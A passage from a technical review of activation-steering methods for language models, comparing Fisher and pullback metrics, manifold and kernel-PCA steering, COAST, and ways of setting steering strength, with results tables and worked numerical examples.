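| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 131 | 17.1% | 49 million |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 8 | 4.3 | 0.10% | 12,000 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 5.6 | 0.14% | 4,000 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 24 | 4.5 | 0.11% | 3,900 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 6 | 3.2 | 0.08% | 120,000 |
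| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 4.5 | 0.11% | 18,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 6.1 | 0.15% | 2,900 |

In GPT-2 Small, the best approximation of G by a multiple of the identity has a relative error above 97 percent at every layer, so equal steps in different directions have very unequal effects. The figures for the 8B models are not strictly comparable because they describe only the 50 retained directions, which limits the effective rank to 50, or 1.2 percent of the width. But the median effective ranks of 3 to 6 are far below that limit, so a handful of directions accounts for most of the measured sensitivity.

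### Results at matched concept change

The experiments cover three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Wang and colleagues searched web text for places where the model's three most likely next tokens were all verbs from the relevant pairs and had a combined probability of at least 70 percent. They used 50 such contexts per verb-form change for GPT-2 Small and Llama, and 100 for Qwen. Each method then had to raise the target form's share of the verb probability to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent.

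To measure off-target KL, they removed the concept's verbs from the vocabulary, rescaled the other probabilities to sum to one, and compared the distributions before and after steering. To compare the methods at equal concept change, they searched between steps for the exact point at which each method reached a target. They included only cases where both methods reached all four targets.

Besides CAA, the table compares FishBack with four other published methods. ActAdd takes the difference between activations on a single pair of prompts, ITI uses probes on individual attention heads, ReFT trains a small change to the activations, and Representation Surgery fits an affine map. Another row shows FishBack with G replaced by the identity, and the last row uses the best of the five published methods for each case. Each cell gives the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL to FishBack's,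 the range of that ratio over the middle half of cases, and the share of cases in which FishBack caused less off-target KL.

| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small, all four layers | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity in place of G | 1.30 (1.03–1.82), 80% | 1.79 (0.90–5.13), 70% | 2.45 (1.38–4.84), 87% |
| CAA | 1.42 (0.81–3.03), 69% | 2.22 (0.88–5.66), 69% | 1.77 (0.94–5.19), 71% |
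| ActAdd | 6.52 (2.32–30.89), 94% | 3.50 (1.63–10.98), 85% | 2.93 (1.38–8.47), 85% |
| ITI | 2.01 (1.11–5.59), 80% | 3.08 (1.05–7.91), 78% | 3.61 (1.37–9.44), 88% |
| ReFT | 2.67 (1.36–8.52), 87% | 2.20 (0.89–5.60), 71% | 1.93 (0.94–5.87), 70% |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (1.16–4.99), 81% | 2.75 (1.06–7.07), 77% | 2.11 (1.00–5.72), 75% |
| Best of the five per case | 1.25 (0.75–2.63), 64% | 1.64 (0.75–4.35), 64% | 1.49 (0.89–4.29), 67% |

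The first row is the best estimate of what the metric itself contributes. The reduction is modest, and the plain direction q did better in 13 to 30 percent of cases. CAA was also competitive, with less off-target KL than FishBack in about three in ten cases.

Excluding unreached targets affects these numbers. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, ActAdd reached only 13 percent of its targets, so its ratio there reflects only those cases. Qwen has the largest saving over the identity metric, but the plain direction reached only 23 to 36 percent of targets in that model, against 68 to 75 percent for FishBack, so the Qwen comparison uses 165 of 600 cases. Wang and colleagues explain that the plain direction advanced too slowly to reach the higher targets in 30 steps. At layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, however, FishBack reached 91 percent of targets, while the plain direction reached all of them.

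FishBack's advantage mostly disappeared at the deepest layer tested in each 8B model, about three quarters of the way through. Each layer had up to 18 statistical tests, which compared FishBack with five published methods and the identity metric on each of three concepts. In Llama, the advantage was significant in 15 of 17 tests at layer 8, 10 of 18 at layer 16 and 1 of 18 at layer 24. In Qwen, it was significant in 15 of 18 tests at layer 6, all 18 at layer 18 and 2 of 18 at layer 27.

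Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a flatter metric. The ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue was a third of its early-layer value in Llama and a fortieth in Qwen, which lowers the limit on the possible saving. This explanation fits Qwen better than Llama, where layers 16 and 24 have almost the same ratio but very different results. They also found that the remaining savings at the deepest layers tended to be larger where q encounters steep directions of G, with rank correlations of up to 0.50 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen. GPT-2 Small shows neither pattern. At layer 11, the advantage was significant in all 18 tests and the correlation was negative, which they leave unexplained.

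### Why the Jacobian is needed

At the last hidden state, J is the identity, so the solution is a multiple of H⁻¹β, the small step used in dual steering. Wang and colleagues tested whether H would also work as the metric at intermediate layers by applying it there directly, keeping the correct q and everything else the same.

H worked badly at intermediate layers. In GPT-2 Small and Qwen, it caused a median of 1.35 to 3.56 times as much off-target KL as G, depending on the layer. It also reached only 13 to 20 percent of targets in Qwen and 22 to 37 percent in Llama, and too few Llama cases remained for a firm comparison. In the 8B models, the direction from H was almost parallel to q at the early and middle layers, with median cosines of about 0.95, so it did little to correct the Euclidean step. In GPT-2 Small, H did change the direction, but it performed worse than the identity at three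 of four layers. Output sensitivity is therefore useful at an intermediate layer only after the Jacobian has pulled it back to that layer.

Wang and colleagues trace the pullback construction to 2018 work on generative models by Georgios Arvanitidis and colleagues, and note that G is the same as the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix used in second-order optimization. Picozzi cites dual steering and FishBack as earlier uses of natural gradient steps to steer language models, and follows both in comparing methods at equal realized change. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) derives the same quadratic penalty for diffusion language models, which refine a text over several steps, and applies it to each step separately. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) and *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues,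 2026) fit a curved surface to recorded activations instead of deriving the metric from the model.

### Predicting the saving in advance

Picozzi tested whether the metric predicts how much the KL differs between the Euclidean step and the damped natural gradient step, as well as which step has the lower KL. Before each intervention, he estimated the ratio of the two steps' KLs for the same change in the objective. He then applied both steps, adjusted their lengths until they changed the objective equally, and measured the actual ratio.

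The test covered 11 models, three objectives, three depths, 12 prompts per objective and three strengths. Of 3,564 planned measurements, 3,515 were usable. The metric predicted the savings with nothing fitted to the results. The median ratio of measured to predicted saving was 0.967 (95 percent interval 0.957 to 0.975), so a predicted tenfold saving was typically about 9.7-fold when measured.

The average saving was 11.8-fold a quarter of the way through the network, 11.1-fold halfway and 6.6-fold at three quarters. Averaged over models, the measured saving fell further short of the prediction as interventions got stronger, from 92 percent of the predicted saving at the lowest strength to 76 percent at the highest.

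For larger changes, Picozzi took repeated steps, each limited to 0.02 nats, and recomputed both the Fisher and the Euclidean direction after each one. Across 216 prompts and 16 models, the Fisher paths accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL than the Euclidean paths for the same change in the objective. This total adds the divergences between successive outputs, so it depends on how finely a path is divided. Splitting one small straight step into ten equal parts would divide the total by about ten without changing the endpoint.

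He also steered two instruction-tuned models with 1.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. For the same average change in behavior, natural gradient steps caused 8 to 74 times less off-target KL than Euclidean steps when steering away from sycophancy, 30 to 190 times less for true statements about capital cities, and 4 to 550 times less for writing style. CAA often failed to reach the required change, but the version he tested averages gradients over the contrasting examples instead of differences in activations, so we can infer little from its failures about CAA as people normally use it.

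### One vector for many prompts

FishBack and most of Picozzi's experiments need a new gradient for every prompt, which limits their practical use. To get a reusable vector, Picozzi averaged the gradients over four donor prompts and used the metric averaged over four reference prompts. He then added this vector to eight new prompts without computing anything for them.

He did this for truthfulness and for resistance to sycophancy in four models with 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The average effect on the new prompts was in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength. The effects were small. The vectors raised the log-odds of the preferred answer by 0.05 to 0.2 on the donor prompts, and the smallest average increase on the new prompts was 0.013, or 1.3 percent in the odds.

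When the vectors had equal effects on the donor prompts, the Euclidean vector changed the continuations of the reference prompts 2.9 to 6.3 times as much. Picozzi did not match the effects on the new prompts, so poor transfer would not have counted against a vector. A single vector computed for both objectives also moved both in the intended direction in every model.

### Why the reported savings differ so much

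The reductions relative to a Euclidean step range from 1.3-fold to 550-fold. The first row below is FishBack's comparison with the identity metric, and the others come from the experiments just described.

| Experiment | Model size | Change in behavior | KL measured | Euclidean KL divided by Fisher KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FishBack | 124 million and 8 billion | Verb form raised to 30–90% | Tokens other than the verbs, at the end | 1.30–2.45 (medians) |
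| Single steps | 125 million to 1.5 billion | Three small changes | Output after the step | 6.6–11.8 (averages by depth) |
| Repeated steps | 16 models | Log-odds up by 0.05–0.4 | Sum over all steps | 11–127 |
| Reusable vector | 410 million to 1.5 billion | Log-odds up by 0.05–0.2 on donors | Continuations of four reference prompts | 2.9–6.3 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 1.5 and 1.8 billion | Equal average change | Off-target tokens or neutral prompts | 4–550 |

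The experiments differ most clearly in the size of the change. Raising a verb form's share from 10 to 90 percent increases its log-odds by 4.4, about 11 times the largest change in the repeated-step experiment. Savings shrink as steps grow, so part of the gap is expected.

The objectives also differ, since FishBack follows a probe averaged over many examples, while Picozzi uses the exact gradient of the log-odds of particular continuations. How q is spread over the directions of G determines the possible saving, as the two-coordinate example showed when q changed from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1).

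Picozzi and FishBack both compare against a Euclidean step along q, but their Fisher steps differ. Picozzi applies the damped solution unchanged, whereas FishBack fixes the step's cosine with q, which can lose most of the advantage over the Euclidean step. FishBack's ratios over published methods such as CAA are a different comparison, because those methods don't follow q.

The KL measures also cover different things. A sum of KL over steps can't be compared with the KL at the end of a path, and FishBack's measure leaves out the verbs, which hold most of the probability. The reusable vector has to work for many prompts, so it can't rely on directions that are harmless for only one of them.

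Model size is the hardest difference to assess. Picozzi's benefit was measured in smaller models, but FishBack's was larger in the 8B models than in GPT-2 Small, so the benefit shows no sign of shrinking with scale. Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of any one of these differences, and nobody has run the two methods on the same prompts.

### Success measured by the minimized quantity

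A natural objection is that both methods choose the step with the smallest estimated KL and are then judged by how small the KL is. Under the quadratic approximation, the Fisher step's KL is no larger than that of any other step that achieves the same change, whatever the model has learned. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that theory settles whether the metric lowers the KL locally, while the experiments test whether the reduction holds at practical step sizes and appears in the off-target part of the output.

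Those questions have uncertain answers, since the estimate could have failed for large steps, as it partly did, and the plain direction won in up to 30 percent of FishBack's cases. Picozzi's prediction test is stronger, because a general tendency for Fisher steps to cause less KL would not produce agreement within a few percent. These results are good evidence that the metric measures and controls KL divergence in real networks, but they don't show whether a steered model with a lower KL is more useful or better behaved.

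FishBack's off-target measure excludes the verbs, so it differs somewhat from what the method minimizes and is less circular than it first appears. Wang and colleagues connect the measure to the method's objective with a theorem like the one for dual steering. They add that the measure captures most of the unintended change when the verbs hold little of the probability, which they say is true of their contexts. But their selection rule requires the verbs to hold at least 70 percent of the probability. The measure therefore misses much of the disturbance that a user would notice. If steering made the model write "creates" where it would otherwise have written "builds", for example, the measure wouldn't capture the difference.

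Few of the reported measures are ones that neither method minimizes, and those few give weaker evidence. One is whether steering reaches the target. FishBack did much better on this than the plain direction in Qwen, but slightly worse at one layer of GPT-2 Small. Another is whether Picozzi's vectors transfer to new prompts. They do, which shows that the direction isn't specific to the donor prompts.

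The most direct check of general ability was a multiple-choice test with 20 questions. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, Euclidean steps caused 36 to 50 times as much off-target KL as Fisher steps, yet the test showed no difference between them. Each question is worth five percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Both kinds of step may also have been too small to affect the answers, in which case a 50-fold reduction in KL would make no practical difference.

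## Curved paths and other measures of distance

The pullback metric G measures how much a small step from one activation changes the model's output distribution, but G itself changes with the activation. Suppose steering raises the probability of "yes" from 1 to 99 percent, a move of 9.2 in log-odds. The Fisher norm of this move, computed at the starting point, is 0.91. At 50 percent, however, the same small change in log-odds has a Fisher norm five times as large as at the start, and adding up the norms of many small steps gives 2.74. Entesari and colleagues point out that the quadratic estimate of KL divergence can be either too low or too high.

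For a path π(t) between two activations, the sum of the small norms is the length

L = ∫ √( π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t) ) dt

A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a given metric G. If G is the identity everywhere, geodesics are straight lines. The path length L depends only on the path, whereas the KL divergence summed over steps shrinks as the steps get smaller.

When every probability distribution is reachable, the Fisher geodesic has an exact form. Taking the square root of each probability places all distributions on a sphere of radius 1, where geodesics are arcs of great circles and the Fisher length of an arc is twice its angle. In the earlier example of moving from "walk" to "walks", the unrelated token "to" has a probability of 29 percent halfway along this geodesic, compared with 20 percent under dual steering and 53 percent on a straight line in the hidden state.

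FishBack also takes many short steps, but it has a target score rather than a fixed endpoint. Even if each step is the most efficient one available locally, the whole path may not be the most efficient.

### Pullback metrics in generative models

Arvanitidis and colleagues used pullback metrics in 2018 to measure distance inside variational autoencoders. These models generate data, such as images, by decoding a short latent vector z into a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for each pixel. The metric on the latent space is

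J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation. The second term is large where the decoder's uncertainty changes quickly. With a decoder built to become uncertain away from its training data, geodesics bend around empty regions. In 2022, Arvanitidis and another group of colleagues replaced Euclidean distance between decoded data with the Fisher metric on the decoder's output distributions, which extended the method to discrete data.

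The metric used for steering, JᵀHJ, has no equivalent of this uncertainty term. A language model computes next-token probabilities for any activation, including ones that no text would produce, and the metric doesn't assign extra length to paths through those activations.

### Three routes from one weekday to another

Wurgaft and colleagues compared three geometries using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B over all questions with the same answer to get one centroid per weekday. The centroids form a loop in calendar order. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that the shortest closed tour visits the seven centroids in this order.

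The flat geometry uses the identity as its metric, so steering from Monday to Thursday follows the straight line between their centroids.

The density geometry uses the identity matrix divided by αρ + β as its metric, where ρ is the density of natural activations and α and β are constants. The length of a step therefore depends on its location but not its direction. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, a step through an empty region is about ten times as long as the same step where the density is 1. In practice, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the centroids and steered along it.

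The output geometry pulls back a metric on the model's probabilities for the seven weekdays, with all other tokens grouped as "other". The metric comes from the Hellinger distance, which is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2. For small changes, it equals the Fisher metric up to a constant factor, except that it does not measure changes among the grouped tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's natural output distributions and searched for activations that would reproduce it, rather than computing the metric directly.

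Steering along the activation curve moved the answer from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than every weekday. Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by accumulating the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ√(p(y)q(y)), from each steered output p to the nearest natural output q.

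| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural outputs, straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Distance from natural outputs, activation curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Match to activation curve (R²), straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Match to activation curve (R²), output-based path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

Steering along the activation curve kept outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones on average. This is good evidence for the method, because the curve was fitted to activations, not to outputs. The method also works on surfaces. When the model learned a 5-by-5 grid of words from its prompt, steering along a fitted surface changed the row without changing the column.

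The evidence that the density and output geometries agree is weaker. The search for the output-based path used only the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most. The R² score also doesn't measure deviation outside the directions that the activation curve spans, so a path could leave the natural region in other directions without lowering its score.

The output-based path also differs from the Fisher geodesic, because it has to follow natural outputs. Suppose each day's natural output gives 80 percent to that day and 10 percent to each neighbor. The shortest Fisher path from Monday to Thursday has length 3.14, and halfway along it Monday and Thursday each have a probability of 40 percent. A path through the natural outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday has a length of at least 5.8. If the model can produce the halfway mixture, minimizing Fisher length favors the direct jump from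 Monday to Thursday, which Wurgaft and colleagues consider unnatural.

### A learned substitute for the output metric

The spline requires labeled centroids and knowing in advance whether they form a loop or an open line. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, avoided both requirements by training an encoder, a small network that maps activations to points whose Euclidean distances match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. The encoder's Jacobian defines the metric. They trained the encoder on about 1,000 activations per task and used an optimizer to adjust about 50 points along each path to minimize its length.

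For weekdays, they also computed the exact output metric by differentiating through the model's remaining layers. This took about three GPU-minutes per pair of days, compared with 30 seconds for the encoder. The two paths differed by an average of 0.2 percent of the distance between their endpoints.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible answers | 7 | 12 | 22 | 91 |
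| Distance from natural outputs, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Distance from natural outputs, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Distance from natural outputs, encoder | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Target probability at the end, straight line or spline (%) | 4.9 | 12.8 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| Target probability at the end, encoder (%) | 20.2 | 46.7 | 7.4 | 78.5 |

The encoder's outputs were much more natural on the two small tasks and less natural on the two large ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the metric, because the straight line and the spline replaced only a 64-dimensional part of the activation and kept the rest, while the encoder method replaced all 4,096 dimensions. All the paths end at the target's centroid, so the higher target probability there must come from this difference, not from the route.

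The experiment has no control that follows a straight line in all 4,096 dimensions, so we also can't tell how much of the improvement in naturalness comes from the metric. The encoder and the exact metric may agree closely because both paths stayed near that straight line.

The baselines also performed poorly. A weekday was the most likely next token at only 4 to 5 percent of the points along their paths. The spline did no better than the straight line, unlike in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment.

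The encoder's paths tended to skip intermediate answers on the larger tasks. They passed through 63 percent of the intermediate weekdays but only 14 percent of the intermediate ages, compared with 95 percent of those ages for the spline. Under a metric that measures only changes in output, a path can be short without passing through the ages in between, so the skipping may be a property of the metric and not just a training failure.

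### Curves from kernel PCA

Curveball Steering, by Raval and colleagues, also follows a curved surface fitted to activations. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight lines along which data vary most. Kernel PCA first applies a nonlinear transformation, here a polynomial of degree 2 or 3, and then does the same, so a straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in activation space.

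For each generated token, the method converts the activation to these coordinates and adds a multiple of the difference between the average positive and average negative example. It then approximately converts the result back to an activation and restores the part of the original activation that the surface doesn't capture.

| Largest increase in choosing the behavior (percentage points) | Accepting correction | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Self-awareness |
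|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, linear | 21 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | 17 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, linear | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | 93.4 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 25.4 |

Curveball had the larger effect in seven of these eight comparisons. In open-ended writing, it scored higher in three of eight comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. For rudeness in Llama, linear steering raised the judge's score by 85.7 points and Curveball by only 26.1. These scores measure only the strength of the effect, so they provide no evidence that staying near the surface protects other behavior. Curveball needs thousands of examples to fit the surface and extra computation for every token.

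Raval and colleagues justify the curved path by comparing geodesic with straight-line distances between activations, using the metric from the 2018 work on autoencoders. A ratio well above 1 is supposed to indicate curvature. But the geodesic distance is in units of activation space, and the straight-line distance is in latent coordinates. Unless they are rescaled first, a decoder that stretches its input tenfold would give a ratio of 10 even in a flat space.

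A curved method adds little where the surface is flat. In *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers between personas, straight and curved paths nearly coincide for pairs with a low ratio, so the ratio can help a user decide whether a curved path is worth the extra computation.

### Penalizing changes along common directions

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method called COAST that uses the statistics of natural activations as a penalty. It keeps the activation's length fixed and requires a chosen cosine with the steering direction. Among the activations x that meet both conditions, it looks for the one that minimizes

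(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), with Σ = E[hhᵀ]

Here h on the left is the original activation, and the average in Σ is over activations from reference text. Σ is the same kind of matrix as the input factor A in K-FAC. The reasoning is that directions common in ordinary text carry features that many tasks need. If Σ is a multiple of the identity, the best solution is Slerp, which rotates the activation straight toward the steering direction.

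Σ contains no derivative of the output, so COAST can protect information that affects later tokens through attention but not the next token. The Fisher matrix for a single token doesn't account for this information. Like the guard-model penalty described earlier, COAST may also protect large activations that have no effect on any output.

In four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, COAST's average steering success ranged from 0.7 points below Slerp's to 2.1 points above it. The two methods' average accuracy on six small benchmarks differed by at most 0.33 points. At the same steering success, accuracy was up to 20 points higher with COAST than with adding a vector, but most of that gain evidently comes from rotating the activation, which Slerp also does. COAST slowed generation by 0.9 to 4 percent compared with no steering.

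Nguyen and colleagues also found that their penalty predicted lost accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. But each correlation combines weak and strong interventions, and stronger steering both raises the penalty and lowers accuracy, so Euclidean length might have predicted the loss almost as well.

### Jacobians without the softmax term

Another approach measures a step by how much it changes the activations at a chosen later layer. Its matrix is JᵀJ, with no H in the middle, where J is the Jacobian from the layer where the step is taken to the later one. The leading eigenvectors are the steps of a given length that change the later layer most. Power iteration finds them by repeatedly multiplying random vectors by JᵀJ, which takes the equivalent of about 15 forward passes per pair of layers and needs no contrasting examples. People use these large-effect directions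 to look for behaviors that a model doesn't normally show, whereas FishBack is designed to find steps with small effects.

Leaving out H can reverse the ranking of directions. Suppose J stretches one direction tenfold and another twofold, and the corresponding entries of H are 0.0001 and 0.25. JᵀJ gives 100 and 4, while JᵀHJ gives 0.01 and 1, so JᵀJ ranks the first direction higher even though it affects the next token far less. Like COAST, JᵀJ includes changes that may matter for later tokens, but it weights all directions at the later layer equally.

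A related tool, the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues, averages the Jacobian of the later layers over many prompts. According to *Activation Flow* (2026), the lens uses this average to read activations as logits.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives instead. Its steering Hessian describes how the loss on the target behavior curves as the steering vector changes. Steering along the sharpest directions moved the behavior the wrong way on 53 to 100 percent of inputs, depending on the condition. Removing the sharp component from a CAA vector typically shortened the vector by less than 3 percent but reduced the curvature along it by a median factor of 4. Like the Fisher approach, this method avoids steep directions, but it does so to keep the intended effect reliable rather than to protect the rest of the output.

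### Angle and length as separate controls

Adding a vector changes both an activation's direction and its length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes CAA as a single step through flat space and spherical steering as movement on a sphere, which keeps the length fixed. For example, an activation of length 10 might have a cosine of 0.1 with the steering direction. Raising the cosine to 0.7 by adding a multiple of the steering vector lengthens the activation to 13.9 and leaves its component perpendicular to the vector unchanged at 9.9. Rotating the activation to the same cosine keeps its length at 10 but shrinks the perpendicular component to 7.1.

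*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the effects of an activation's direction and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity worked about as well when every activation had the same length, while probes given only the length performed near chance, so the direction carries the concept.

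The activation's length still affected text quality. At a cosine of 0.7, rotating the activation and then lengthening it by 20 percent reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with rotation alone, while steering scores changed by no more than about 2.5 points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for information unrelated to the concept, which fits the shrinkage in the example. They tested no increase above 20 percent, so the best length may be greater. The method adds almost no computation, but the user has to choose two numbers instead of one.

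A Fisher matrix G computed at the starting activation may not reveal this effect. Just before a final RMSNorm, for example, changing only the activation's length barely affects the output, so the Fisher norm of that change is close to zero. At earlier layers, a longer activation makes the additions from later layers relatively smaller. The benefit that Aparin and Gaintseva measured appears mainly after a large rotation, far from the starting activation where a one-step method computes G.

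### Cheap steps and natural activations

These methods differ in which steps they treat as harmful. The Fisher norm penalizes changes in output, even if the activation remains natural. Manifold steering aims to keep the activation natural, however much the output changes. COAST penalizes movement along the directions in which natural activations are largest, although such movement is often the most natural.

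The two-coordinate example from the previous section illustrates the conflict. G has entries 1 and 0.04 on its diagonal, and both coordinates raise the score equally. Suppose natural activations have mean zero, with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, and steering starts at the mean. Let C be the diagonal matrix of these variances. Each column gives the step that raises the score by 1 while minimizing a different quadratic penalty. C⁻¹ measures distance in standard deviations, and C is COAST's penalty without its fixed length.

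| Matrix in the cost | Identity | G (Fisher) | C⁻¹ (natural) | C (COAST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.04, 0.96) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) |
| Estimated KL (nats) | 0.130 | 0.019 | 0.490 | 0.020 |
| Standard deviations from the mean | 5.0 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

The Fisher step causes the least KL but ends almost ten standard deviations from the mean. The natural step causes about 25 times as much KL. COAST's penalty agrees with the Fisher norm here only because the coordinate that varies little also has little effect on the output.

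Unnatural activations can be a concern even when the estimated KL is low. *Activation Flow* cites a finding by Mishra and colleagues that steering vectors move the residual stream to points that almost surely no prompt produces. The Fisher metric may also be less meaningful in directions that natural activations never take. Earlier work showed that one can manipulate a classifier's gradients by changing how it responds away from natural data, and *How to track your tangent space* (2026) extends this result to activations. G is built from such gradients, so two models that behave identically on all natural activations could have different Fisher metrics.

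The same work cites Wurgaft and colleagues as showing that leaving the natural region can destroy fluency, but their weekday experiment measured the distribution over answers, not the quality of longer text. A Fisher step that ends at an unusual activation but barely changes the output may be harmless for the next token. It is less certain to be harmless for a long reply, because the model also uses the altered activation to compute later tokens.

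The weekday test of the exact output metric comes closest to a direct comparison, but its baselines were unequal, so the question remains open. Wang and colleagues cite manifold steering and Curveball but did not compare FishBack with either. A fair test would adjust each method to produce the same concept probability, then measure KL divergence, distance from natural activations and the quality of whole replies.

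One could also combine the two measures by replacing the identity in the damping term with C⁻¹, so that damping penalizes unnatural steps instead of long ones. In the example, damping of 0.01 gives the step (0.51, 0.49), which is almost the same as the Euclidean step and has a KL of 0.133 nats and a distance of 5.0 standard deviations. With thousands of dimensions, the compromise could be much better, because many steps have nearly the same effect on the output and the method could choose the most natural one.

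## Choosing how strong an intervention should be

After choosing a steering vector or a weight change, we still have to decide how strongly to apply it. For small changes, doubling the strength roughly quadruples the KL divergence. If we know the Fisher norm of the vector, we can use this quadratic estimate to calculate the strength that should reach a given KL limit, but the result is only as accurate as the estimate.

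### Setting the strength by trial

People usually try several strengths, as with CAA, and keep the best compromise. The result rarely carries over to another vector or layer, partly because vectors and activations differ in length. Some people therefore make the added vector a fixed fraction of the activation's length, such as 5 percent. This is reasonable because transformer layers normalize an activation before using it, and adding a vector of length 1 to an activation of length 20 turns it as much as adding one of length 10 to an activation of length 200. However, the fraction is still a Euclidean measure.

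Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyze the effect of strength in a simplified model. It has one free vector per context followed by a softmax, it has learned its training data perfectly, and each concept is a set of tokens. The steering vector is a difference of averages, as in CAA. Let m(y) be the amount by which one unit of this vector raises the logit of token y. As the strength α grows, the softmax formula gives

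d log p(y) / dα = m(y) − m̄

where m̄ is the average of m under the steered prediction. This average rises with α, because probability moves toward tokens with a large m. A token with a middling m gains probability until the average overtakes its own value, and then loses it again.

Suppose three tokens have m = 0, 1 and 2 and start with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent. The middle token's probability peaks at 32 percent at a strength of 2.25 and falls to 14 percent at a strength of 4. If the three had started at 50, 40 and 10 percent, the middle token's probability would have peaked at a strength of 0.8. The best strength therefore depends on the prompt as well as the vector.

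In the simplified model, the target concept's overall probability rises along an S-shaped curve as the intervention gets stronger, and tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found broadly the same patterns in eleven language models. In the exceptions, a punctuation mark became the most likely token over some range of strengths, and the text degenerated.

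They also derive the effect on cross-entropy, the model's loss on ordinary text. For small α, the loss rises by ½α² times the variance of m(y), averaged over contexts, where y is drawn from the model's prediction. This variance is the squared Fisher norm of the steering vector. In a perfectly trained model, the rise in loss is therefore the average KL divergence, so limiting one limits the other. A real model fits its data imperfectly, so a small step could in principle lower its loss, even though KL divergence can only rise from zero.

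The loss grows quadratically only when the steering strength is near zero. At very large strengths, the steering vector is much larger than the original activation, so after normalization the output no longer depends on the prompt and the loss levels off. Tests on a million tokens of web text showed both the quadratic growth and the leveling off.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens. The next step is to search below that strength for the one that makes the concept appear most while keeping the rise in loss within a set limit. This still requires a search, but over a much smaller range.

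### From a KL budget to a strength

Adding αv causes a KL divergence of about ½α²vᵀFv. Setting this equal to a budget of ε nats and solving for α gives

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

Activation steering uses G in place of F. The formula requires only the squared Fisher norm of v, so it doesn't involve inverting a matrix. Doubling the Fisher norm of v halves the strength.

The two tokens from the first worked example show how this can go wrong. The budget is 0.1 nats. One vector raises the logit of a token with probability 0.5, and the other raises that of a token with probability 0.01.

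| | Token with probability 0.5 | Token with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Fisher norm of v | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Strength from the formula | 0.89 | 4.49 |
| Exact KL at that strength (nats) | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strength that gives exactly 0.1 nats | 0.91 | 2.67 |

The formula is nearly right for the likely token, but for the rare one it produces a KL divergence almost six times the budget. As the rare token's logit rises, the token stops being rare, and the output becomes far more sensitive to that logit than it was at the start. In the expansion of the KL divergence, the cubic term equals the quadratic term multiplied by α(1 − 2p)/3. This factor is zero for p = 0.5, but about 1.5 for the rare token at a strength of 4.49, so the cubic term is larger than the quadratic estimate. Keeping the factor below 0.1 for the rare token would require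 a budget of less than 0.0005 nats.

The error also depends on the sign of the change, which the formula does not account for. Lowering the rare token's logit by 4.49 causes a divergence of only 0.035 nats. The same strength can therefore cause more divergence than intended when it promotes an unlikely output and less when it suppresses one.

### Asking for 0.1 nats and measuring the result

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) used this formula and then checked the divergence it produced. They steered trained game-playing policies, which assign probabilities to actions, rather than language models. To build a steering vector, they took the gradient of each recorded action's log-probability with respect to the activations, weighted it by the reward that followed, and averaged over the recordings.

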